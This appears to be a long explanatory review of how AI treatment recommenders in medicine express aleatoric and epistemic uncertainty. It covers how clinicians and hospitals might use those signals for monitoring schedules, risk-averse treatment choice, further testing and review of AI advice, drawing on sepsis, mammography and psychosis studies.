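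The researchers then designed schedules that keep the risk of a serious event before the next check below the same limit for everyone. A limit of 0.5% would cut nursing time for checks by 34%. Patients with scores of 0 to 3 would be checked every 12 hours, and those with scores of 8 or more every 15 minutes, as a stand-in for continuous monitoring. But about three quarters of all measurements give a score of 2 or less, and Briggs and colleagues warn that the added risk to patients with these low scores could outweigh the benefit to the sickest patients.

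The interval formula suggests why. In the first table, the best schedule leaves high-risk patients more likely than others to deteriorate before the next check. Setting the same limit on that risk for everyone therefore devotes too much of the available nursing time to high-risk patients and too little to the rest, at least if an hour's delay is equally harmful to both. There is also no agreed limit, and because the study used only past records, it could not show whether a new schedule would save lives.

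Intensive-care monitors already track blood pressure and heart rate continuously, so watching a patient in septic shock more closely mostly means having a doctor return before the next four-hour step or repeat a blood test. This takes more resources than five minutes of a nurse's time, but the patient is also much more likely to deteriorate than one on a general ward.

### Watching helps only if staff can act

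A check prevents harm only if the steps before and after it also succeed. *The continuum of critical care* describes a "chain of prevention" made up of staff education, monitoring, recognising deterioration, calling for help and responding effectively. If a check detects 80% of deteriorations, staff call for help in 80% of those cases, and treatment then prevents the harm half of the time, an early check on a deteriorating patient avoids an average of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 6.4 units of harm instead of 20. The break-even risk then rises from 5% to about 16%. If no treatment would help, extra checks cannot improve survival at any level of risk, although the patient may still need attention for pain or distress.

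*Initiatives to detect and prevent death from perioperative deterioration* similarly distinguishes failing to detect a complication from failing to treat it adequately. More frequent checks help only with detection. *Prognostic Value of Traditional and Optimised Vital Sign Thresholds* reports no documented effect of NEWS on illness or death, whereas hospitals with rapid response systems, which send a team to deteriorating patients, have had better outcomes. Those hospitals may differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that detection achieves little without a good response.

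### Why variance can pick the wrong patients

The monitoring calculation uses the risk of deterioration and the harm that staff can prevent. It does not use the variance of the outcome, which is how the 2021 method measures aleatoric uncertainty. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance depends only on the risk:

| Risk of death | Variance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |

If a ward watched patients according to variance, a patient with a 90% risk of death would get less attention than one at 50%, and only as much as one at 10%. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians could focus on the patients with the highest uncertainty and leave those with high confidence "under the care" of the AI. If the ward measured confidence by variance, it would leave the AI to care for a patient who is very likely to die. Clinicians can't tell from the variance whether extra attention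 would save that patient.

The rule works better where every patient's risk of death is below 50%, because variance then rises with risk and ranks patients in the right order. This is true of most hospital wards. The rule misranks the sickest patients, who are common in intensive care.

Variance also doesn't reflect timing. Suppose two patients each have a 50% risk of a fatal deterioration within 90 days, so both have a variance of 0.25. For one, the risk is spread evenly over the 540 four-hour steps in that period, at about 0.13% per step. An extra check would avoid 0.026 units of harm on average, far less than the 1 unit needed to justify it. For the other, all of the risk falls in the first two days, at 5.6% per step. An extra check during those days would avoid 1.1 units on average, just enough to justify it.

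When outcomes are measured on a scale, unexpectedly good results raise the variance as much as equally unexpected bad ones. If 90% of patients score 60, the variance is 144 whether the other 10% score 100 or 20, but the doctor needs to prepare for a bad outcome only if they score 20.

### Measuring the bad outcomes directly

The most useful number for deciding how often to check a patient is the probability of a specific bad event within a set time, such as the chance that blood pressure falls below target in the next four hours despite the recommended dose. A doctor can use that probability directly in the monitoring calculation. A system trained only to predict survival at 90 days does not predict it, so developers would have to train a separate model for short-term events.

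Researchers often compare treatments by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome among the patients who do worst, often the worst 10%. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) first estimates the whole range of outcomes on each treatment and then ranks the treatments by a chosen criterion. Ranking by the average outcome across all patients suits a doctor who is neutral about risk. Ranking by a low quantile, such as the 10th percentile, is more cautious but does not show how badly the patients below it do. CVaR includes those patients' outcomes, so it is better suited to rare but severe harm. The framework also includes a criterion based on how people perceive gains, losses and probabilities, for cases where the patient's own attitude to risk should count.

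CVaR is much less useful for yes-or-no outcomes. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the worst 10% of patients average 0 whenever the risk of death is 10% or more, so CVaR is the same for risks of 50% and 90%. The same thing happens in ARISE FLUIDS (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026), a trial in early septic shock that compared early vasopressors and restricted fluid with more fluid and later vasopressors. The main outcome was the number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 90, with 0 for anyone who died. Because 16.4% died in the early-vasopressor group and 14.4% in the other, the worst tenth of each group averages 0 days. Researchers would need to look at a larger share of patients or compare the death rates.

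Estimates of the worst outcomes also need a lot of data. With 100 patient records for a dose, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes comes from only ten patients, so its epistemic uncertainty can be large even when the estimate of the overall average is fairly precise.

However, a doctor who uses CVaR because outcomes vary also gets some protection against errors in the model's probabilities. Qi, Pang and Liu (2019) point out in *Estimating Individualized Decision Rules with Tail Controls* that maximising CVaR is equivalent to preparing for the worst case when the true distribution of outcomes differs from the estimated one within certain limits. If CVaR covers the worst 10% of outcomes, the limit is that no outcome may be more than ten times as likely as the model estimates.

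### Accepting a slightly worse average

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) observes that a clinician may prefer a treatment that is slightly less effective on average if its outcomes vary much less. Suppose two treatments lead to these health scores, where higher is better:

| | Score for 90% of patients | Score for the worst 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 80 | 10 | 73 |
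| Treatment B | 75 | 35 | 71 |

Treatment A is 2 points better on average, but the worst-off tenth do 25 points better on B. If the doctor ranks treatments by (1 − *w*) × average + *w* × CVaR, B ranks higher once *w* exceeds 2/27, or about 7%, so a small extra weight on the worst outcomes is enough to change the choice.

If the scores already reflect how much each outcome matters to the patient, the average fully accounts for the bad outcomes, and A is the better choice. Giving the worst 10% extra weight would count them twice. But the scores in medical data are often too crude to reflect what matters to patients. In ARISE FLUIDS, a patient who died and a patient who survived but spent all 90 days in hospital would both score 0, though few patients would consider those outcomes equal. The best remedy is a score that reflects what patients care about. Where none exists, CVaR is a reasonable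 way to notice when the treatment with the best average does much worse than its rival in the worst 10% of cases.

Heart-rhythm drugs involve a similar choice. Scridon and colleagues report that amiodarone controls the rhythm better than dronedarone, but dronedarone is generally less toxic in some respects. They add that one patient may want the best possible rhythm control, while another may refuse the risk of toxicity or the frequent tests.

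A treatment policy can also benefit one group of patients at the expense of another. *Learning Robust Treatment Rules for Censored Data* (2024) gives an example from cancer care, in which maximising average survival can favour a treatment that greatly helps patients with a fairly good outlook but substantially shortens other patients' lives. Unlike the risk shared by patients whose data are identical, this harm is likely to fall on patients the software can identify in advance, so whether to accept it is a question of fairness as well as of attitude to risk.

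Caution need not lower the average outcome. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) trained software to choose HIV treatment in a simulator, with a goal that combined the average outcome and the worst 10% of outcomes. The software did better on both than methods that aimed only for the best average. Those methods had evidently not found the policy with the best average, since no other policy could have beaten it on that measure. The result is encouraging for learning software, but it came from simulated patients.

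### Smaller steps and a rescue plan

Doctors can also reduce the harm from a bad response by giving treatment in smaller steps. If only half of patients respond to fluid, a doctor could give 250 millilitres as a test, then another 250 only to those who improved. Compared with giving everyone 500 millilitres at once, this would spare each non-responder 250 millilitres of useless fluid. However, responders would get their second portion later, and the method would not suit an antibiotic, which needs an effective dose from the start.

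Reversibility matters for the same reason. A nurse can turn down a vasopressor infusion within minutes, but fluid that has leaked into the lungs is much harder to remove. In ARISE FLUIDS, 5.0% of patients in the group that received more fluid developed fluid in the lungs, compared with 0.6% in the early-vasopressor group, whose extra fluid mostly came in portions of 250 millilitres. The trial did not test small portions on their own. Peake and colleagues acknowledge that biased reporting may account for part of the difference, because staff knew which treatment each patient received.

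A rescue plan sets out in advance what will prompt a change of treatment. Doctors in the trial could give extra fluid to the early-vasopressor group if, for instance, urine output stayed below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour for two hours, or if lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, rose despite treatment. Staff also reassessed every patient at least hourly for the first six hours. In the monitoring calculation, a good plan makes each check more valuable because it raises the chance that staff respond effectively.

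Patients and families should hear the range of outcomes as well as the typical one. The sepsis system in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* estimates the full distribution of outcomes for each treatment, partly so that clinicians can see that range. In ARISE FLUIDS, patients spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. A family told only that this is typical might be unprepared for a death. They would understand the situation better if they also heard that about 15 in 100 such patients die, and that the middle half spend roughly 55 to 83 days out of hospital.

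### Spread, near ties and missing trials

People may call a treatment decision "inherently uncertain" for three reasons, and only the first is aleatoric uncertainty. Outcomes may vary widely, two or more treatments may have expected outcomes too close to separate (a near tie), or there may be no trial comparing the treatments.

| | Widely spread outcomes | Near tie | No comparative trials |
|---|---|---|---|
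| What doctors do not know | How this patient will do | Which option is slightly better | Which option is better, and by how much |
| What would reduce the uncertainty | A measurement that tells patients apart | A very large trial, seldom worth its cost | A randomised trial |
| What to do meanwhile | Prepare for failure | Choose by side effects, cost or preference | Treat any ranking as provisional |

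Spread and near ties can each occur without the other. Two drugs that each cure 95% of patients are tied, although outcomes hardly vary. If one drug cures 60% and another 30%, outcomes vary widely with either drug, but the choice is easy.

The lack of trials leaves a gap in medical knowledge as a whole. Neither of the software's two uncertainty estimates measures this gap, because adding more patient records does not remove hidden confounding.

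Septic shock has involved all three. Before ARISE FLUIDS, doctors did not know whether early vasopressors were better than more fluid, and guidelines made no specific recommendation about when to start vasopressors. Peake and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 patients at 51 sites and analysed 963 of them. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 2.7 days. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 7 days, so doctors now have evidence of a near tie on this measure, though individual outcomes still vary as widely as before.

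The trial left more doubt about deaths. The early-vasopressor group had 2 more deaths per 100 patients, but a trial of this size is compatible with anything from about 2.5 fewer to 6.6 more. Narrowing that range to 1 death per 100 either side would take roughly 20,000 patients. In *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, from the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, which coordinated the trial in that country, the investigator Peter Jones concludes that clinicians can safely use either approach. That seems a sensible guide to practice, though the figures do not rule out an important difference in deaths. Meanwhile, doctors can choose on other grounds. Patients given vasopressors early had less fluid on the lungs, but 76.5% of them went to intensive care, compared with 67.8% of the others, which matters when beds are short.

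Medical ethicists call the state of knowledge that justifies such a trial equipoise. Fernandes, Patino and Ferreira (2026), in *Evidence-based uncertainty*, define it as genuine, rational uncertainty about whether one treatment is better than another. Dewar, Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *What do we talk about when we talk about “equipoise”?*, note that the word seems to have several definitions. The most influential distinction comes from Freedman (1987), who in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* separated theoretical equipoise, in which the evidence for two treatments is exactly balanced, from clinical equipoise, in which expert clinicians honestly disagree about which is better.

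Theoretical equipoise is too fragile to be a useful standard, because a single result or even a hunch can upset it. Clinical equipoise can last even if every doctor involved has a preference, as long as each accepts that competent colleagues have reasons to disagree. Freedman argues that a trial is ethical if it begins in clinical equipoise and its result could reasonably be expected to settle the dispute.

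By this standard, a treatment recommender's ranking of one dose above the others does not end clinical equipoise, even if the model assigns that ranking a high probability. Freedman gives a preference ethical weight only if it rests on public evidence that convinces the clinical community, and a ranking learned from past records will seldom meet that test. If experts still disagree about the dose, a hospital can ethically randomise patients between the recommended dose and usual care, even if its own doctors suspect the recommended dose is better.

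## Reading the two signals together

A doctor sees both signals for the same patient and should read the epistemic uncertainty first, because a model with few similar patients on record cannot reliably estimate how much their outcomes vary.

### Why a low spread may mean nothing

If half of a group of similar patients recover on a dose, but the records contain only four of them, there is a one in eight chance that all four had the same outcome. The software would then estimate that outcomes do not vary at all. On average, the variance within a sample of *n* patients is 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance, so the estimate from four records is, on average, a quarter too low. A method can also overestimate the variation, as Valdettaro and Faisal's first prior did when it made transitions look almost random.

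Neural networks can overestimate or underestimate aleatoric uncertainty when an input is unlike their training data. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and then tested them on pictures of clothes. The entropy of a network's prediction was high for ambiguous digits and low for clear ones, as it should be. But it could take any value for clothes, and networks trained on the same data could give very different values for the same picture. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for inputs like those in the training data.

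If an ensemble gives two patients the same total uncertainty but one has more epistemic uncertainty, the entropy split implies that the models' predictions for that patient must have lower average entropy. At least one model therefore rates the less familiar patient as the more predictable of the two. A hospital that had bought only that model would have no other predictions to compare with it.

Their own method first measures how close an input lies to the training data, and uses the estimated spread only if the input is close. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis warning system that works in a similar order. It gives a risk score only if the patient resembles those it learned from, and otherwise shows "indeterminate". That happened for about 20% of readings from patients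 without sepsis and 8% from patients with it. At a second hospital, COMPOSER raised 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than a plain neural network, though the two also differed in other ways.

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how users should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. It seems fairly clear, though, that a low score from a well-informed model is a reason to check a patient less often, whereas an indeterminate result is not.

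A low epistemic uncertainty estimate does not guarantee that a recommendation is reliable. *Not Just How Much, But Where* notes that Monte Carlo dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty and can produce confident predictions for inputs far from any training data.

### Four patients

The clinician from the weighting example expects treatment A to do 2 points worse than B, with a standard deviation of 4, while the model predicts that A will do 4 points better. Four patients differ in the standard deviation of the model's estimate (2 or 8) and in their predicted chance of deteriorating within four hours (2% or 20%). Because both chances are below 50%, the outcome's variance is also lower at 2% than at 20%.

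The advice gets a weight of 0.8 or 0.2, as before. The predicted risk needs discounting too. Suppose the average patient on the unit has a 10% chance of deteriorating within four hours, which at the earlier costs makes a check every four hours ideal. If the model's prediction gets the same weight as its advice and the unit's average gets the rest, a 2% prediction from the less informed model becomes

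0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%.

The earlier formula for the best interval between checks then gives these results:

| Model's standard deviation and predicted risk | Weight of the advice | Treatment | Risk after weighting | Check about every | What else to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points, 2% | 0.8 | A | 3.6% | 6.7 hours | Nothing extra |
| 2 points, 20% | 0.8 | A | 18% | 3.0 hours | Decide now what to try if A fails |
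| 8 points, 2% | 0.2 | B | 8.4% | 4.4 hours | Ask a colleague, and find out what makes the patient unusual |
| 8 points, 20% | 0.2 | B | 12% | 3.7 hours | Ask a colleague, and have a rescue plan ready |

The predicted risk changes the interval from nearly seven hours to three when the model is well informed, but the same two predictions change it only from 4.4 hours to 3.7 when the model is not. In the second case, the doctor can largely ignore the predictions and should give more weight to bedside observations, which can replace the unit's average in the calculation.

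A doctor who is uneasy about checking the last patient less often than the second, when both have a predicted risk of 20%, could check the last patient every three hours. This would raise the total cost by only about 2%, because the cost curve is flat near its lowest point.

Using one weight for both the advice and the risk is a simplification. If doctors on the unit have nearly always chosen B, the records may support a good estimate of the risk on B but only a very poor comparison with A. A doctor could then rely on the predicted risk when choosing B but not when choosing A.

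### When another test or opinion is worth having

The table's recommendations include a colleague's opinion for only two of the patients because the opinion is likely to change only their treatment. Suppose the colleague is as good as the clinician and makes independent errors. With a model standard deviation of 2, the colleague's opinion would reverse the choice of A less than once in 10,000 cases. With a standard deviation of 8, it would reverse the choice of B about 37% of the time, and the patient would gain about 0.6 points on average.

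This average gain from learning something before deciding is called the value of information, and it is zero if no answer could change the decision. *DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026) gives a short proof for laboratory tests. If the same treatment is best after every possible result, the patient gets that treatment with or without the test, so the test adds cost and delay without changing the expected outcome.

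The reasoning builds on the treatment threshold, which *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975. It is the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available would be indifferent between treating and not treating. If treatment brings a benefit *b* to a patient with the disease and a loss *l* to one without it, the threshold is

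*l*/(*b* + *l*).

Allenbrand, who works for the testing company Quest Diagnostics, applies this to the decision whether to start antibiotics for a 71-year-old with suspected pneumonia and a 30% chance of bacterial sepsis. With *b* = 100 and *l* = 55, the threshold is 35.5%, so without a test the doctor would not start them. A blood test for procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, is positive in 77% of patients with the disease and 21% of those without. A positive result raises the probability to 61% and a negative one lowers it to 11%, so the doctor would start antibiotics only after a positive result.

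*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives a formula for the value of a test when the doctor would otherwise not treat. It is the benefit to patients whom the test correctly identifies, minus the loss to those it wrongly flags:

0.3 × 0.77 × 100 − 0.7 × 0.21 × 55 = 15 units.

Allenbrand puts the test's cost and delay at 3 units, so it is well worth doing.

Suppose the procalcitonin result is positive and the doctor considers measuring lactate as well. A high lactate would raise the probability from 61% to 75%, and a low one would reduce it to 52%. Both are above the 35.5% treatment threshold, so the doctor should give antibiotics either way and the lactate test has no value for this decision. Yet the diagnosis is very uncertain at 61%, where the variance is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25 and higher than the 0.21 before any test. Software that recommended more tests whenever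 uncertainty was high would therefore recommend measuring lactate here.

Allenbrand chose the benefits, losses and lactate figures for illustration. Doctors would probably give antibiotics to a patient this ill without waiting, and they measure lactate for other reasons, such as judging how severe the illness is. The argument against the second test applies only to the decision about antibiotics.

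A later version of COMPOSER applies similar logic to alarms. It uses a language model to search the clinical notes for signs of sepsis or of conditions that resemble it, but only when the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75. Without this search, it sounds the alarm for higher scores and stays silent for lower ones. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised the share of correct alarms from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of sepsis cases detected barely changed (72.9% to 72.1%). Results were similar when the researchers ran the system live in two emergency departments.

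### Five rules from CURE-AI

Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, published a more general set of rules in November 2026. Their software would respond to uncertainty as follows:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold and some of the model's inputs are missing, ask the clinician for the missing data.
2. If aleatoric uncertainty is above a threshold, no inputs are missing and the model's explanation of its prediction is stable, accept the variation as biological and discourage further tests.
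3. If total uncertainty multiplied by the clinical risk of the decision is above a safety threshold, leave the decision to the clinician.
4. If the recommendation conflicts with a mandatory protocol, withhold it, or refer the conflict to a supervisor when the risk is high enough.
5. If the prognosis is uncertain and the observations cover too short a period to show a trend, wait and reassess.

The same 20% uncertainty can therefore lead to different actions, depending on its source. If a laboratory value is missing, the software requests it. If the uncertainty comes from biological variation, the software recommends standard care without more tests. In cancer surgery, where a mistake would be very harmful, the software leaves the decision to the clinician.

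CURE-AI is a conceptual design that has not been tested clinically. Zikos and colleagues illustrate it with one invented patient and leave each hospital to set the thresholds. They say the design would need revision if clinicians using it did not order fewer inappropriate tests or violate protocols less often than with standard systems.

The rules have a gap where the order of reading the two signals matters most. For a patient with a very rare combination of illnesses and complete test results, epistemic uncertainty is high, but rule 1 does not apply because no data are missing. Rule 2 does not require epistemic uncertainty to be low, so if the estimated spread is also high and the explanation looks stable, the software could recommend that the doctor accept the uncertainty as biological variation when it really comes from a shortage of similar patients. Adding "and epistemic uncertainty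 is low" to rule 2 would fix this.

Rule 1 also ignores the value of information, since it would request a missing result even if it could not change the treatment. Rule 4 is ambiguous because the text describes a supervisor stepping in when following the protocol could endanger the patient, but the formula appears to use the risk of the AI's recommendation. Rule 5 makes sense for a change of insulin dose, the paper's example, but a patient in septic shock may not survive the wait.

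### Seven grades of certainty

*Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that instead merges the two signals into a single graded answer. The model, developed with data from a drug trial in 446 patients with a first episode of psychosis, predicts whether a patient's symptoms will be in remission four or ten weeks after treatment starts. It estimates epistemic uncertainty with dropout, which gives a best-case and a worst-case probability around each prediction.

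The three probabilities are then combined using fuzzy logic rules, which can treat a probability as partly "high" and partly "very high" at once. The result is one of seven grades: definite, probable or unsure remission; definite, probable or unsure non-remission; and "unsure". High epistemic uncertainty moves the result towards the middle, so a predicted 100% chance of remission can end up anywhere between 60% and 100%.

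The researchers tested the model in six scenarios, which differed in how far ahead it predicted and how many weeks of data it had. The table shows median results for remission of symptoms:

| Predictions used | Share of patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 61% |
| All except "unsure" | 90% | 67% |
| Only "probable" and "definite" | 48% | 86% |
| Only "definite" | 16% | 95% |

This is a large improvement for the patients who still get a prediction, but the figures need confirming in new patients. The ten-week predictions involved only 72 people, so "definite" covered 11 to 15 of them, and one error would change the accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points.

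The figures also imply that predictions in the three "unsure" grades were right only 24% to 49% of the time, depending on the scenario. If the model merely lacked information about these patients, about half of its predictions should have been right. The model may tend to predict the wrong outcome for some group of patients, or something in the evaluation may make the confident predictions look more accurate than they are. Van Opstal and colleagues had no outside dataset on which to test these explanations.

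A single grade is easy to use and shows a doctor how far to rely on a prediction, but not why the prediction is uncertain. A middling probability with little epistemic uncertainty can get the same grade as an extreme probability with a lot of it. In the first case the doctor should prepare for either outcome, while in the second it makes more sense to look for another source of information.

### Thresholds and what is at stake

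How certain a prediction must be depends on what the doctor would do with it. If acting on a correct prediction gains *G* and acting on a wrong one loses *L*, acting is worthwhile when the accuracy is above

*L*/(*G* + *L*).

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct decision does good, a prediction is worth acting on when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a mistake does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, and if it does nine times as much, 90%. In the psychosis results, "probable" predictions on their own work out at about 81% accurate. That might be good enough for deciding how soon to see a patient again, but it would be a poor basis for tapering an antipsychotic, where a mistake could bring the psychosis back.

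Treating despite uncertainty can be right even when the stakes are high, because withholding treatment can be the worse mistake. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that in a country where malaria is common, fever alone justifies treating a young child if no test is available, since the disease can kill and the drug is fairly cheap.

They also don't always mean that more tests are needed. In Allenbrand's sepsis case, if the benefit of treating a patient with the disease were 450 units instead of 100, the treatment threshold would fall from 35.5% to 10.9%. The patient's probability of disease would then exceed the threshold even after a negative procalcitonin result, so the doctor should give antibiotics straight away. Allenbrand also says that waiting for information may make less sense when missing a case would be worse.

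### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

Festor and colleagues suggested in 2021 that clinicians could concentrate on the patients with the highest uncertainty and leave the others to the AI. Ranking patients by outcome variance can pick out the wrong ones, as the monitoring calculation showed. Epistemic uncertainty looks like a better guide, since the model's advice is weakest when it is high. But under this plan, any errors the model makes with low uncertainty receive the least scrutiny.

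Reviewing only the high-uncertainty recommendations is still worthwhile if doctors use the time they save to catch enough of the errors among them. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations. Of the 60 with low uncertainty, 3 are wrong, and of the 40 with high uncertainty, 10 are wrong. If doctors review all 100 and catch half of the errors in each group, 6.5 remain on average. If they review only the uncertain 40, they miss all 3 low-uncertainty errors, so they must catch more than 65% of the other 10 to leave fewer errors overall. If a low-uncertainty error does twice as much harm, perhaps because nobody notices it at the next step either, they must catch more than 80% to reduce the total harm.

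The closest thing to a test comes from breast cancer screening. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past mammograms. Under the strategy studied, AI alone would read the mammograms for which its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists would read the rest, as they normally do for every mammogram. The researchers used half of the mammograms to set thresholds and the other half to test the strategy. AI alone would have read 38% of mammograms. Cancer detection would have been 6.6 per 1,000 women instead of 6.7, and the share of women called back for further tests would have stayed almost the same.

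These results support the plan, with a small caveat. Among the mammograms with low uncertainty, the AI detected 85.4% of cancers and the radiologists 88.9%. The AI would have missed one cancer that screening had found, an early one in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist also missed it, and it was found because a second radiologist disagreed, but under the new plan no radiologist would have read her mammogram.

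A Swedish trial with 105,934 women provides stronger evidence for a more cautious plan (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). At least one radiologist read every mammogram. AI decided whether a second would read it too, and marked suspicious areas. Cancers found between screenings were no more common than with standard double reading (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women), and screening detected 80.5% of cancers instead of 73.8%. However, the AI sorted mammograms by the risk of cancer, not by its own uncertainty.

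Treatment recommendations are a harder case than mammograms. A biopsy or a later diagnosis usually shows whether a mammogram reading was right, but nobody learns how a patient would have done on a different dose. Hidden confounding can also make the software almost certain of a wrong answer, as in the earlier vasopressor example, and the plan would leave those patients to the AI.

The patients whose treatment the model is most uncertain about are also not always the ones who benefit most from a doctor's attention. If two doses work almost equally well, the model may be very unsure which is better, but an hour of the doctor's time would help the patient little.

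A hospital that uses uncertainty to decide how closely doctors review each case should still have them review a random sample of the confident cases. If the system makes 600 confident recommendations a month and 5% are wrong, a one-in-ten sample will contain about three errors. If the error rate tripled, the sample would contain about nine, and doctors would have a fair chance of noticing the increase, provided they can recognise the errors.

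## How people respond when shown the two signals

Under the 2021 reading rules, doctors should discount advice when epistemic uncertainty is high, and keep the advice but watch the patient when aleatoric uncertainty is high. In the few experiments that have tested whether people treat the two differently, participants estimated house prices or insurance costs rather than treating patients. They gave advice less weight when either kind of uncertainty was high, but did not clearly discount it more for epistemic uncertainty in any of the experiments.

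### Guessing house prices

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, ran two experiments, each with 80 US residents. Participants saw four facts about a home, such as its living space and the typical income in the area, and guessed its price. They then saw an AI's estimate as a price range and could change their guess. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first guess towards the advice:

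(revised guess − first guess)/(AI's estimate − first guess).

The middle of the range served as the AI's estimate. If someone first guesses $300,000, sees a range centred on $400,000 and settles on $350,000, they give the advice a weight of 0.5.

In one experiment, half the participants read that the ranges reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other half that they reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Everyone had to pass a quiz on the meaning of their term. The narrowest ranges extended 3% either side of the estimate, and the widest 90%. When a participant's first guess lay outside the range, the fitted weight fell from nearly 0.9 for the narrowest ranges to about 0.57 for the widest "data" ranges and 0.42 for the widest "knowledge" ranges. The gap between the two groups was in the direction the reading rules recommend, but it was not statistically significant (p =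 0.08).

Participants also could not tell from the label how wrong the advice was. The researchers had shifted the midpoint of every range away from the true price in proportion to the stated uncertainty, whichever label it carried, so people who ignored the label were no worse off.

When people's first guess already lay inside the AI's range, they moved it only a quarter to a third of the way towards the middle, however wide the range was. Holstein and colleagues point out that a wide range is more likely to contain the first guess, so very uncertain advice can look like confirmation. A doctor with a moderate dose in mind could likewise mistake a recommendation that covers almost any dose for support.

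The other experiment comes closer to what a hospital would show. Everyone saw a range for the total uncertainty, and half of the participants also saw separate ratings of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, from "very low" to "very high". Each person priced 16 homes, one for every combination of ratings. The table shows how much the weight of advice fell, compared with a "very low" rating, when the first guess lay outside the range:

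| Rating | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| High | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Very high | −0.27 | −0.24 |

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant, and they were in the opposite direction from those in the one-label experiment. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. In at least half of the responses to two very high ratings, people ignored the advice entirely.

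Splitting the uncertainty hardly changed the average weight of advice, which was 0.475 when people saw only the total and 0.446 when they saw the two ratings (p = 0.315). However, people who saw the two ratings rejected highly uncertain advice more often. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and after correction for multiple tests the effect was significant for aleatoric uncertainty (p = 0.026) but narrowly missed significance for epistemic uncertainty (p = 0.053). The evidence is therefore stronger that the split made people reject advice with high aleatoric uncertainty, which does not justify rejection under the reading rules.

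Holstein and colleagues suggest that epistemic uncertainty stands out when people see it alone, but that they treat it as just another part of the total uncertainty when it appears beside aleatoric uncertainty. They propose that a diagnostic system might show only epistemic uncertainty when a patient has a rare condition. The proposal is worth testing, but it relies on the difference that had a p-value of 0.08, which the two-label experiment did not reproduce.

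### How different should the responses have been?

In the earlier weighting example, raising the standard deviation of the model's error from 2 to 8 points cut the ideal weight on its advice from 0.8 to 0.2, while aleatoric uncertainty did not change it. The same reasoning applies to house prices, because unpredictable variation makes everyone's guesses worse without making the advice less useful relative to the person's own guess.

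Holstein's participants did not come close to this pattern, even though they had just completed a four-part tutorial on the two kinds of uncertainty and passed a quiz after each part. At the "very high" rating, they gave slightly more weight to advice with epistemic uncertainty than to advice with aleatoric uncertainty (a difference of 0.05, 95% interval −0.04 to 0.14). If they did discount epistemic uncertainty more, it was by very little compared with the difference of 0.6 that the weighting example calls for. The comparison is rough, because the ratings ranked each kind of uncertainty from low to high and did not correspond to particular standard deviations.

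In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with the help of an AI. Showing either kind of uncertainty reduced their reliance on the AI compared with showing the prediction alone, but aleatoric uncertainty reduced it significantly more, which is the wrong direction. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025) reports the same task, number of participants and main result, so the two papers almost certainly describe one experiment and should count once. Aleatoric uncertainty may have reduced reliance more because "randomness in the data" sounds as if nobody could predict the cost, while "limited knowledge" sounds like an ordinary weakness in an adviser.

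A doctor could have a good reason to respond as these participants did. Outcomes that look random in the software's data may be partly predictable to a doctor at the bedside. If so, when the spread is wide, the doctor's own observations could explain more of the variation, so it is reasonable to give the advice less weight. Holstein's participants had little such extra information, since they knew only four facts about each home.

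### How physicians handle bad doses

Researchers have not shown physicians the two signals in experiments on treatment decisions, but they have studied how physicians respond when some of the advice is poor. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians each assessed six septic patients in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the doses. The researchers wrote the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

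The physicians also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have stopped the dose or asked for a senior opinion for 92% of the unsafe recommendations.

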